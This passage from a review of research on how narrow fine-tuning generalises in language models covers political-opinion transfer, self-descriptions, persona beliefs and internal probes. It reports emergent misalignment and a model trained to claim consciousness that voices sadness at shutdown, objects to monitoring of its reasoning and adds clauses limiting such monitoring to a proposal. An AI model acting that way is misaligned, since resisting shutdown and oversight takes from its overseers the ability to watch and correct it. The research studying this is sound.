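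The best-known example of narrow training having broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated tasks. Graham and colleagues could not reproduce it using examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning. But *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post, reports that examples in a prompt were enough to give three models a persona that carried over to other subjects. The method failed with several other datasets, including one of bird names.

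### Favourite sports teams

Most of the economics answers gave reasons for their position. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) used answers almost as short as "Yes", typically just a team name such as "Clemson football". Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy learned to answer with 98 teams from coastal US states, and the other with 99 teams from the South.

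Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative, matching the politics people associate with those regions. He registered nine questions in advance, on topics such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties. The models had to answer each question with a single digit from 0 to 9, which usually showed how strongly they supported something. Terry took the five most probable tokens for each answer and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one.

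The untuned model put more than 95 per cent of the probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned copies spread their answers more widely, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. For example, the untuned model rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while both copies often gave 0.

But the two copies resembled each other on most questions, and neither leaned clearly left or right. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, which is usually a conservative position, and of abortion, which is usually a liberal one. Since the copies had learned opposite regional loyalties, the changes most likely came from something their training had in common.

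Terry's follow-up questions count against one explanation a defender of the mixture might give for the more varied answers, that training had replaced one cautious assistant with many opinionated Americans. He prefilled some of the unusual ratings and asked the copies to explain them, 50 times each. The untuned model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, but the copies occasionally gave 1. If that 1 came from a speaker who opposed gay marriage, the explanation should come from the same speaker.

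The explanations sometimes matched the ratings. In one reply, the southern copy wrote that it had chosen 1 to show that it did not support gay marriage. In others, it said that it should have answered 9, or called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal copy, asked to explain its strong support for abortion, once produced a sentence about anxiety and taco ingredients. Both copies also had trouble explaining ordinary answers, which the untuned model could nearly always explain.

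Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to state opinions at all, since the untuned model usually denies having any. They may also have become less able to answer consistently, which would make the wider distributions mostly noise. Either change would affect both copies alike, and the copies' confused explanations fit a disruption to their answers better than an adopted ideology. A third copy trained to name favourite colours would help to show whether the topic of sport mattered.

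The experiment is weak evidence against mixtures in general because it used only one copy per region and nine questions in one format. Also, no real fan has 99 favourite teams, so the data may not have suggested any speaker whose politics the model could infer.

### Stated opinions and implanted facts

Training can also give a model facts that support an opinion and leave it to draw the conclusion. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares this with training on the opinion itself. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' answers shifted less the further a question was from the training topics, but the training also affected their behaviour on a practical task that tested for gender bias.

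In the other experiment, the researchers used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of disease. The models' attitudes changed on questions directly about these subjects, but their answers to loosely related questions and their behaviour on practical tasks did not. The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts do.

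If a language model is a mixture of possible speakers, training it on conversations should shift its opinions on other topics more than training it on documents. In a conversation, the model is trained on the assistant's own replies, so a conservative reply is evidence about the assistant's character. A report on factory farming could come from many authors, so the model can learn to predict it without changing the character who answers users.

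The experiments also differ in the format and content of their training data. *From Style to Facts*, a study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that models generalised new knowledge much better from questions and answers than from documents, so format alone could explain some of the difference in results. Content may matter too, because a fact supports a recommendation only in combination with a value. A model can learn that doctors overdiagnose a disease and still recommend the same test, because it gives more weight to missed cases. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents did apply the false baking temperature they had learned to practical tasks, but in those tasks the fact directly determines what to do. Researchers could separate the effects of format and content by training models on a stated preference and on a set of facts, each in both formats.

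OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares versions of a model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly in fictional scenarios, and then trained further to reason. On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the versions differed in the expected direction. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the two scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than a version that had seen no such documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made good AI behaviour more salient, whichever way the fictional systems behaved. The further training may also have weakened the documents' effect, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the document format.

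*Ethics based refusals without ethics based refusal training*, another forum post, describes training a model to say that certain things are bad and why, with no examples of refusing requests. Under some conditions, the model became more likely to refuse to help with those things. This worked with the doctrines of Catholicism and of a religion the experimenter had invented. No believer in the invented religion can have written any of the model's original training text, so selecting an existing speaker can't fully explain the result. The model may have started from religious speakers in general and learned the new doctrines from the fine-tuning data, which would go beyond reweighting existing speakers.

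### From a mixture of speakers to a single Yes

The economics experiment is the best evidence for the mixture, because opposite training moved the same model in opposite directions on ten subjects it had not trained on. But the network could produce that pattern without separate speakers if it had something like a general political setting that affects many topics. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reports neurons that fit this description. The comparison of conversations and documents is compatible with both accounts. The sports experiment supports neither, since regional loyalties had no consistent effect on the models' politics.

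None of these experiments trained a model on a single yes-or-no answer. The economics copies learned from 200 paragraphs of argument, which narrow down who might be speaking far more than the word "Yes" does. The sports copies learned bare answers, but they learned about a hundred different ones.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) describes an experiment closer to answer-only training on opinions. Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, to give each answer letter in a Pew survey question a probability equal to the share of respondents who chose it. Training on one topic, such as politics or religion, improved the match with respondents on nearly all the others. The gains were largest between topics that seem related, such as the pandemic and trust in institutions.

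Part of this apparent spread of opinions from topic to topic may come from the model giving less extreme probabilities. In a version of the experiment that mixed all topics, training cut the average distance between the model's answers and the respondents' from 0.22 to 0.13 on new questions. Adjusting the untuned model's temperature, which teaches it nothing about any topic, cut the distance to 0.17. The trained model also became less certain and less accurate on general-knowledge questions, another sign that training had affected how it chose answer letters. Jo saw no difference in its free-text replies, including those on the death penalty and universal healthcare.

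The developer of the car model would therefore need at least three copies, one trained to say Yes to the ban, one trained to say No, and one trained on a balanced set of unrelated yes-or-no questions. She should ask each copy both whether the city should introduce congestion charges and whether it should reject them, to rule out a general habit of saying Yes. She should also ask the copies to write about congestion charges in their own words, since Jo's model changed its letters without visibly changing its prose.

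## Whether the model adopts a character or acquires a belief about itself

The developer of the car model could also ask it about itself. Suppose the copy trained to answer Yes now describes itself as a supporter of car-free cities. It may be producing the words of a character who holds that view, or it may have acquired a belief about its own position, which it could use when answering other questions. Several groups of researchers have trained models on choices, claims or reactions and then recorded how the models' descriptions of themselves changed.

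### Choices that reveal a taste for risk

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, studied behavioural self-awareness, which they define as a model's ability to describe its own tendencies without examples of them in the prompt. They used GPT-4o to write 500 questions, each with two options, such as a guaranteed $50 or a 50 per cent probability of winning $100. The questions avoided words such as "risk" and "chance". The training target was only the letter of the riskier option, and a second dataset reversed every answer, so copies of a model trained on opposite answers can be compared. Unlike training on a single yes-or-no answer, however, each dataset has many different questions, and its answers all follow one rule.

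The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on each dataset and asked both to describe their behaviour towards risk in one word. The risk-seeking copy answered "bold" 54 per cent of the time, "aggressive" 23 per cent and "reckless" 20 per cent. The risk-averse copy always answered "cautious". The untuned model most often answered "balanced" (34 per cent) or "cautious" (29 per cent).

The copies also differed consistently on seven other questions. One of these stated that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked what photosynthesis is, without asking the model to describe itself. The results were similar with Llama-3.1-70B instead of GPT-4o, and with training on other tendencies, such as short-sighted decision-making.

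A model can describe itself accurately without self-knowledge. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses this concern as "causal bypassing", a term from Morris and Plunkett. Training might push the network towards everything connected with risk, so that it picks risky options and, separately, gives more probability to the word "bold". One of Betley and colleagues' results is some evidence for this. When they asked "How risk-seeking is my friend Lucy?", the risk-seeking copies tended to call Lucy risk-seeking too, though less strongly than they did themselves. A model's belief about itself would not explain its answer about Lucy.

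The researchers almost eliminated this effect by adding training questions about six other people, answered as the untuned model would answer them. The copies then described other people, including people not in the training data, much as the untuned model did. They still described themselves as risk-seeking nearly as strongly as before. The original data had shown only one decision-maker, so it didn't indicate whether the taste for risk was specific to the model or shared by everyone.

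Very small changes to a network can produce these self-descriptions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single rank-one adapter, the smallest possible kind, is enough. It also reports that one steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal state, reproduces the whole behavioural effect. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a similar result by Atticus Wang and colleagues and concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is at least partly introspective. But a vector that pushed the whole network towards risk would also change the choices and the self-descriptions.

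Lindsey reports another result that is harder to explain this way. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using a randomly generated weight for each attribute of the options. When choosing a flat, for example, a model might have to give rent a large weight, size a small one and noise almost none. The models could then report their weights accurately without being shown any of their own choices. Random weights don't match any familiar character, and a general push towards one kind of word would not produce a different figure for each attribute.

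### Its own goal and another character's

To test whether models can tell their own tendencies from someone else's, Betley and colleagues used a game called Make Me Say, in which one player tries to get the other to say a codeword without saying it first or revealing the aim. The researchers had GPT-4o play against a smaller model, kept only the games GPT-4o won, and cut each one off before the codeword appeared. Copies of GPT-4o trained on games with the codeword "bark" could then pick that word from a list of 100 with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

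In a further experiment, the training data contained two kinds of game. In one, the model played as its usual self with one codeword, such as "bark". In the other, it was instructed to simulate "Quanta-Lingua" (an invented name), and the codeword was "ring". Five models were trained this way and five with the codewords swapped. When asked which player was more likely to steer a conversation towards a given codeword, the models gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.82.

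A model could do well on this question by knowing only one codeword, so the researchers replaced one option at a time with a tempting invented name, such as "RingBot" when the codeword was "ring". When RingBot replaced "you", the models still gave the correct answer, Quanta-Lingua, a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.01 for the untuned GPT-4o. When a tempting name replaced Quanta-Lingua, they gave the correct answer, "you", a probability of only 0.18, again compared with 0.01. They had apparently learned both goals, but had learned the other character's better than their own. Betley and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already given the models fixed ideas about themselves, for example that they are safe assistants.

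A mixture of speakers can explain how a model plays each part, but not how the usual assistant can describe Quanta-Lingua's goal, because the training games never show the assistant talking about Quanta-Lingua. The network must store this information in a form it can use outside the role, as one would expect of a belief. But the belief is about which player has which goal, and "you" is only one of those players.

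Self-reports of this kind need a control. In another version of the game, the codeword depended on a code number in the user's message. The trained models assigned a probability of 0.95 to the statement that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message. Control models, trained on the same conversations but with no connection between number and codeword, assigned it 0.75. Without the control, a researcher would have greatly overestimated the first group's self-knowledge.

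### Training a model to say it is conscious

GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it says that it is conscious and has feelings, while still identifying as an AI. This is the model that Graham and colleagues tried to imitate with ten examples in a prompt. Chua and colleagues then tested 20 preferences that did not appear in the training data, on subjects such as survival, memory and moral status. They took no position on whether language models are conscious.

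The trained model's output sometimes included expressions of sadness about being shut down, requests for persistent memory, objections to people monitoring its reasoning, and claims that it deserved moral consideration. The attitudes it expressed changed most on self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of its reasoning. They did not clearly change on having a physical body or on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

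Some of its actions changed too. When a simulated user invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, it sometimes added clauses that limited the surveillance. It did this openly, and it stayed helpful on tasks it said it disliked.

Two controls test whether any unusual training on self-description has the same effect. One copy learned to say it was running on a toaster, and its behaviour did not differ significantly from the untuned model's. Another learned to deny being conscious in equally short answers. A separate copy that claimed to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one that claimed to be a conscious AI, so the original effect doesn't seem to come simply from a shift towards human speakers.

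Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, changed in the same directions but less. A system prompt telling the untuned GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect than fine-tuning. The model could therefore already produce these attitudes before training, as the reweighting claim requires. But the prompt may work either by asking for a character or by giving the model a premise to reason from, so this result doesn't show which of the two fine-tuning did.

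Smaller models can also learn to talk about feelings without changing much else. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model graded its own answers to questions such as "Do you fear death?" Training rewarded one set of copies for the answers that sounded most like those of a being with an inner life, and gave a second set the opposite rewards. Copies in the first set expressed anxiety about ceasing to exist, but still said they were AI when asked whether they were human.

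They scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower than the oppositely trained copies on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.2 to 1.6 points higher on questions where users sometimes offered an opinion about the answer. These effects are small. The training questions covered self-preservation directly, so the experiment can't show whether a wish to survive follows from a claim to have feelings.

A model that claims to be conscious might internally represent that claim as false. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) reports a check for this kind of mismatch in ordinary open models, which deny being sentient. Classifiers that use a model's internal states to estimate whether it represents a statement as true gave no sign that the models were lying. Running the same check on copies trained to claim consciousness would help show whether the training changed what the model believes or only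 what it says, provided that the classifiers work on claims about consciousness.

### Preferences the model may already have had

In the forum discussion of the consciousness study, one commenter argued that GPT-4.1 already had views on how people should treat a conscious AI, and that it had only learned from training that it was one, without acquiring new preferences. To test this, the commenter asked the untuned GPT-4.1 to rate 20 ways of treating a "conscious AI". It gave +5 to granting moral consideration, +4 to greater autonomy, 0 to red-teaming and −4 to deleting the system's weights.

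These ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the results for the trained model, so the old ratings account for about 59 per cent of the variation in the new attitudes. The commenter called this a low-effort test because it used one prompt, a single answer from GPT-4.1, and another model's paraphrases of the questions. With only 20 items, a 95 per cent interval for the correlation would run from about 0.5 to 0.9, and this doesn't include any variation between GPT-4.1's answers.

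In the commenter's explanation, the model already held that a conscious AI should not have its weights deleted without good reason. Training added only the belief that it is a conscious AI, which led it to conclude that people should not delete its weights. The commenter describes the result as "still mostly ChatGPT having ChatGPT preferences". On a role-play account, by contrast, the model has adopted the whole outlook of a conscious AI from fiction.

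Chua agreed that most of the preferences were unsurprising, but asked why models differ, such as why Claude Opus 4.0 talked less about wanting autonomy than the trained GPT-4.1 did. He also asked why training had produced a conscious AI that was friendly to people, when the original training text contains many that are hostile. The commenter answered that models already differ in their views on how to treat conscious AI, and that Claude had rated the same questions somewhat differently. Chua later explained that "new preferences" meant preferences that the untuned GPT-4.1 did not express about itself, and accepted that they might come from its original training text.

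Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by first training a model to hold that consciousness gives an AI no claim to survival or privacy, and then training it to say that it is conscious. If the model reasons from a belief about itself, its attitude to shutdown should hardly change. If it adopts a familiar character, it should object to shutdown anyway, because conscious machines in fiction usually do.

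Another commenter worried that the training answers sounded unlike anything GPT-4.1 would write, and that a model might change its wider attitudes only when trained on data so unlike its own writing. Chua first pointed to the toaster control, whose answers were just as unlike the model's. He later trained a copy on answers the model itself had produced, with the same settings and number of examples, and the effect was larger than with the original data.

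Chua suspects the difference comes from the length of the model's own answers, which dwell more on consciousness and emotion. Long answers also make it harder to keep the tested preferences out of the data, a problem he had warned about earlier, giving the example of an answer that mentions anger at being shut down. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that the wider change depends on unnatural training text. It also fits the reweighting claim, since training a model on its own answers makes it more likely to repeat what it could already produce.

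### Reactions to everyday events

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck held that people's core beliefs about themselves, such as the belief that they are incapable, shape how they react to events, what they remember and how they explain what happened. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses his theory to predict how training would affect a model. The researchers chose six beliefs in three pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable.

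For each of the six beliefs, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the perspective of someone who held that belief. All six sets used the same questions, such as "What went through your mind?", which asked only for an immediate reaction. The reactions rarely named the belief. The researchers trained six adapters for each of ten models, which ranged from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

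To test the models, clinicians wrote 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine other raters, most of them psychiatrists or trainees in psychiatry, matched 79.5 per cent of the replies to the intended belief, where guessing would give 16.7 per cent. The researchers took a model's choice to be the reply with the highest average log-probability per token. They excluded the questions that asked for an immediate reaction. The remaining questions covered general statements about oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

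Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average, because each of these questions had six replies. After training, they chose the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time, a rise of 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points. Copies trained on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events did not show the same pattern. In the three models where the researchers compared each belief-trained copy with a neutral one, the belief-trained copy always chose the belief it was trained on more often. This comparison mattered most for "worthy", because even neutral training made the models choose it 14 to 24 points more often.

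Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in four ways and measured how many percentage points each way added to the share of replies expressing the trained belief.

| How training presented the reactions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| As the thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| As the model's own written record of its thoughts | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
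| As examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the most important factor is that the model produces the reactions as its own replies. If the models had learned the sentences only as text, the presentation should not have mattered. Speaking as oneself can't be the whole explanation either, because Sam's thoughts had more effect than a record in the first person.

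### Wording, tone or belief

Wu and colleagues compared three things that training might have taught the models. If the models had learned only the wording of the reactions, their answers to other kinds of question should change in no particular direction. If they had learned a gloomy or cheerful tone, all three gloomy beliefs, or all three cheerful ones, should become more common. If they had learned the belief itself, that belief should increase the most.

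Wording explains part of the effect. The researchers ranked the test questions by how much more closely the reply for the trained belief resembled the training text than the other five replies did. The change was 39 points in the third of questions where this difference was largest, but still 15 points in the third where it was smallest. Tone also explains part of the effect. If only tone mattered, the three beliefs with the trained tone would each get a third of the choices that had that tone. The trained belief got between 46 and 52 per cent of them.

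The one exception was training on "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". The clinicians had also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

The subject of the belief also mattered. Training on "incapable" gave replies expressing "capable" an advantage over other cheerful replies, and the same held for the other pairs. The models may therefore have learned partly to talk about competence, whether they called themselves capable or incapable. But in the researchers' statistical model, the trained belief had about twice as large an advantage as its opposite.

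The most serious difficulty comes from a check with a neutral prompt. If training raises the probability of the reply "I always get things wrong" almost as much after "Say something." as after a missed deadline, the model has become more likely to produce that sentence whatever the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score after "Say something." from its score on the test question, the change in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and was no longer larger for the trained belief than for others with the same tone. Beck's theory also predicts that people express a belief most strongly in situations that concern it, but the models did not show this pattern.

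A test on factual questions gives better evidence of a belief, because the answers do not resemble the training reactions. The researchers added the option "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They had predicted that the pair "incapable" and "capable" would differ most. Without the extra option, both copies got about the same number of questions right. With it, the incapable copy gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable copy did on the questions that both had got right.

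The copies had probably not just memorised the phrase "I don't know". It occurred in only 4 of the 343 reactions written from "incapable", and in 5 of those written from "worthless", which had a smaller effect on the test. The incapable copy was compared with a copy trained on the opposite belief. Some of the difference may come from the capable copy becoming too ready to answer, so the incapable copy did not necessarily abstain three to six times as often as the untuned model.

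The incapable copies were also 9 to 14 points more likely than the capable ones to stop trying after hearing that an answer was wrong. Believing they were worthless made models less likely to state a need of their own, such as rest. Believing they were unlovable or lovable had no clear effect on their behaviour.

The trained belief persisted in other roles, though the shift was smaller. During training, an instruction described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When that instruction was removed, or replaced with one describing the model as a helpful assistant, the shift was 44 to 88 per cent as large as with the original instruction. Stating the belief in the prompt, without fine-tuning, reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 comparisons, so most of these effects do not depend on fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only to mean a pattern of responses,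 and they did not test whether these patterns last through long conversations or survive contrary evidence.

It is less clear whether these beliefs are about the model itself. The researchers rewrote the test questions to ask about Sam, and about someone called Jordan who had never appeared in training. For each way of presenting the reactions, the models' judgements of themselves, Sam and Jordan changed by similar amounts, at most 2.4 points apart. The models applied what they had learned to people in general, as with Betley and colleagues' question about Lucy.

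### Qwen's mistakes

A forum post, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, describes an attempt to separate what a model treats as true from what its character believes. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach Qwen3-32B that "Qwen3" holds a particular false belief, such as that lipoic acid plays no part in a certain enzyme's work. The documents also stated that the belief was false.

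If the network predicts what the Qwen character would say, it should repeat the false claim when the system prompt calls it Qwen, but give the correct answer when the prompt calls it Claude. If the network is the Qwen character, with that character's honesty and all of the network's knowledge, it should give the correct answer under either name. The Claude prompt serves as a control because training might have made the false claim seem true to the network under every name.

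The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens each, mixed with twice as many ordinary web pages. They then asked it 8 questions about what Qwen believes and 8 about the claim itself. Under every system prompt, the model's answers attributed the false belief to Qwen. But they presented the falsehood as fact more often when the prompt named the model Qwen than when it named the model Claude or gave no name. An explicit request to role-play as Qwen had the largest effect.

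The model made harmful mistakes much less often than harmless ones. The researchers taught it that Qwen wrongly believes a poisonous nickel compound can form only at high temperatures. Even when the prompt called it Qwen, the model stated this falsehood less often than the one about lipoic acid. The same was true of false beliefs about two other dangerous chemicals. If the model were only predicting Qwen's answers, the potential for harm should make no difference. The harmful claims may have been less plausible, but the researchers doubt that this explains the difference.

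There were exceptions. The model repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under Claude's name as under Qwen's, and it hardly learned one harmless falsehood about haemoglobin. In a further test, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025 along with the information that Qwen's knowledge ends in October 2024. The model then refused to answer because of that date in 5 per cent of cases under Qwen's name, 2 per cent under Claude's and 17 per cent when asked to role-play as Qwen.

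When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model reported Qwen's false belief correctly but did not adopt it under any name. They conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor of its character, but mostly like the character itself. They had expected a much stronger effect and consider the result negative.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the model treats "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as the documents say Qwen behaves. To rule this out, the researchers propose training the model to identify as a particular character and then testing it without a system prompt.

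### When the two accounts differ

If the same character answers every question and reasons consistently from what it says about itself, both accounts predict the same replies, even though the role-play view attributes the belief to the character. The same problem arises for introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concedes that simulated introspection is hard to distinguish from real introspection, and that it is somewhat unclear how to define the difference.

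When the experimenter changes the speaker, a belief that belongs to one character should disappear, but a belief of the model's own should remain. Qwen's harmless mistakes mostly fit the first description, and the reactions in Wu and colleagues' study fit the second better. But the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" is a weak test, because a helpful assistant can be confident or timid. In the earlier mixture of a cyclist and a motorist, enough training outweighed even an explicit request for the motorist. A stricter test would be to tell the incapable copy to answer as a self-assured expert and check whether it still chose "I don't know" for questions it could answer.

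The accounts also differ over content that no existing character could supply, such as Plunkett and colleagues' random weights or the codeword of the invented Quanta-Lingua. Selecting among characters the model could already produce does not explain how it learned this content. If training also changes the character, then the character has learned something new about itself, and the remaining disagreement is largely about whether to attribute the belief to the character or to the model.

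The developer of the car model could use Betley and colleagues' method and ask the Yes copy, the No copy and the untuned model for one word describing their attitude to cars in cities and another describing how readily they agree with people. If training taught a habit of saying Yes, the second answer should change more than the first. She should also ask what Lucy thinks of cars. If the Yes copy describes both itself and Lucy as supporters of the ban, training has probably made it more likely to describe anyone that way, and its description of itself is poor evidence of a belief about its own position.

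## What changes inside the network

Researchers call the information in a network's internal states a representation, and the step from those states to an answer the readout. Training might change the car model's representation, for example by linking a ban more closely with clean air than with lost trade. Or it might change only the readout, so that the same representation leads to a different answer. Either change turns a No into a Yes, so we can't tell from the answer which one happened.

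### Probes, hybrids and swapped states

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) combines several ways to tell whether fine-tuning changed the information a model holds or only how the model uses it to answer. The simplest is to train a linear probe on the original model's states and test it on the fine-tuned model's. If the probe still works, both models probably hold the information in the same form. However, a probe can find information that the network never uses for its answer.

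Another method is to combine the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other. This works because both versions have the same structure and started from the same weights. If the untuned car model output Yes after its first eight layers were replaced with those of the trained model, those layers would be enough to change its answer. But these hybrids sometimes behave unlike either version, and the layers that transfer a difference in behavior need not be the ones that compute it.

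A more precise method is to copy internal states from one model to the other at chosen positions in the prompt. Each token has a state in every layer, which can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. Suppose a prompt describes a traffic plan and then asks for a verdict. A researcher can copy the fine-tuned model's states for either the plan or the question into the original model and see which change alters the verdict. By the middle layers, though, the question's states contain much of what the model took from the plan. Copying them there can show that the difference is present at that layer, but not which computation produced it.

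### Human or AI?

Laubrock gave German texts to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. The texts were students' chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, along with AI-written counterparts. This question has a correct answer for every text, unlike the car question, so Laubrock could score the probes and the models' answers against the same key.

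He recorded how strongly each model preferred the answer "AI" to "human" for each text, and scored these preferences with d′, a measure of sensitivity from psychology. Given one AI text and one human text, a d′ of 0 means that either is equally likely to get the stronger preference for "AI". At a d′ of 1, the AI text gets it in about 76 per cent of such pairs. A negative d′ means that the human text tends to get it. A general tendency to answer "human" affects all texts equally, so it does not change d′.

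Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers mostly scored near zero, and often below it. Post-training lowered these scores by a further 0.34 on average (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size would take a model from ranking 50 per cent of pairs correctly, which is chance, to about 40 per cent. Scores fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, but only 8 of the 18 showed a fall under all three wordings of the prompt.

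A simple classifier that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the probes' success doesn't mean that the models had a concept of AI authorship. The models' states contained the cues that such a classifier needs, but the models did not use them well in their answers.

To locate the change, Laubrock used models whose developers had published the versions between training stages. One was Apertus, an open Swiss model with 32 layers. On the textbook summaries, its d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during supervised fine-tuning and stayed near zero afterwards. When Laubrock replaced the fine-tuned version's layer-16 states for the text with the base model's, d′ barely changed, to −0.11. When he instead replaced the states for the question and the words that cue the answer, d′ rose to 0.41. Halfway through the network, the difference was in how the model processed the question.

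In the lower layers, the states for the text also carried part of the difference in Apertus, but none of it in OLMo 2, the other model he examined this way. The hybrids are harder to interpret. One that combined the first eight layers of the fine-tuned Apertus with the base model's later layers scored −0.50, worse than either version. Early layers clearly matter, but some of that score may come from combining layers from two versions.

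### Two thousand labels

In part of his study, Laubrock examined what answer-only training changes inside the network. He trained copies of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. For some copies, he added about 2,000 news texts, each with a one-word judgement of whether a human or an AI had written it. One group of copies got correct labels and another got random ones. A third group got the same texts with an unrelated yes-or-no judgement about their subject. The table gives the d′ of the answers, averaged over three training runs.

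| Texts judged | No added judgements | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on the newspaper segments and the textbook summaries, though different AI models had written those texts. On the chat messages, the same training made the answers worse than chance. Yet probes still separated human from AI chat messages almost as well as in the base model, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42. Probes also transferred between the base and trained models with almost no loss at the text positions, but much less well at the last position, where the answer forms.

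Laubrock proposes that the model learned to answer using features that mark AI-written news, and that these features point to the wrong answer in chat messages. To test this, he trained a probe on news in the base model and applied it to the chats. Its scores for individual messages had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the copies trained on correct labels, compared with 0.32 for classifiers based on words and 0.43 for those based on short strings of letters. The probe's correlation with the answers of the copies trained on random labels was 0.04. The copies trained on correct labels were apparently using information that the base model already represented.

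This is close to what the reweighting claim would predict inside a network, since training connected an answer to existing information. Training did more than make one answer more common, which would have left d′ unchanged. But the correct labels varied from text to text, as the flight recommendations did, so the model had to base its answer on something in the text. Training the car model on a repeated Yes doesn't require this.

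The experiment also does not explain why OLMo 2 showed the original drop after its official fine-tuning, which used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights. The copies trained only on ordinary conversations did not reproduce that drop.

### When the representation changes too

Post-training had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, which gives the highest measurable d′, 4.54. Four of the six base models answered much less accurately than the probes, and post-training improved all four. The last column gives the largest share of this improvement that Laubrock could transfer to the base model by replacing only its states for the statement with those of the trained model.

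| Model | d′ of answers, base | d′ of answers, after post-training | Share transferred by the statement's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 45% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 19% |

In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the network encoded a negated statement. Laubrock made the swap at layer 12 and kept the base model's higher layers and its states for the rest of the prompt. Those higher layers could already use the new states to give correct answers. The result was similar, at 75 per cent, when the statement came before the question, so the model could not have been using the question to process the statement. In Apertus, most of the improvement appeared instead at the positions after the statement. The Gemma figures are less reliable because the base models gave little probability to "True" and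 "False".

Another probe suggests what had gone wrong in the base models. Laubrock trained it on statements without a "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it ranked false negated statements above true ones, seemingly because it responded only to whether the city and the country belonged together. Herrmann and Levinstein had found a similar weakness in earlier probes. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way ranked true negated statements above false ones, though far from perfectly in OLMo 2.

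The training data may explain why post-training improved judgements of truth but harmed judgements of authorship. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, while a keyword search found no requests to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. Laubrock treats this evidence as only suggestive, because a keyword search can miss examples and other material may have taught the models to handle negation.

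### Refusal in base models

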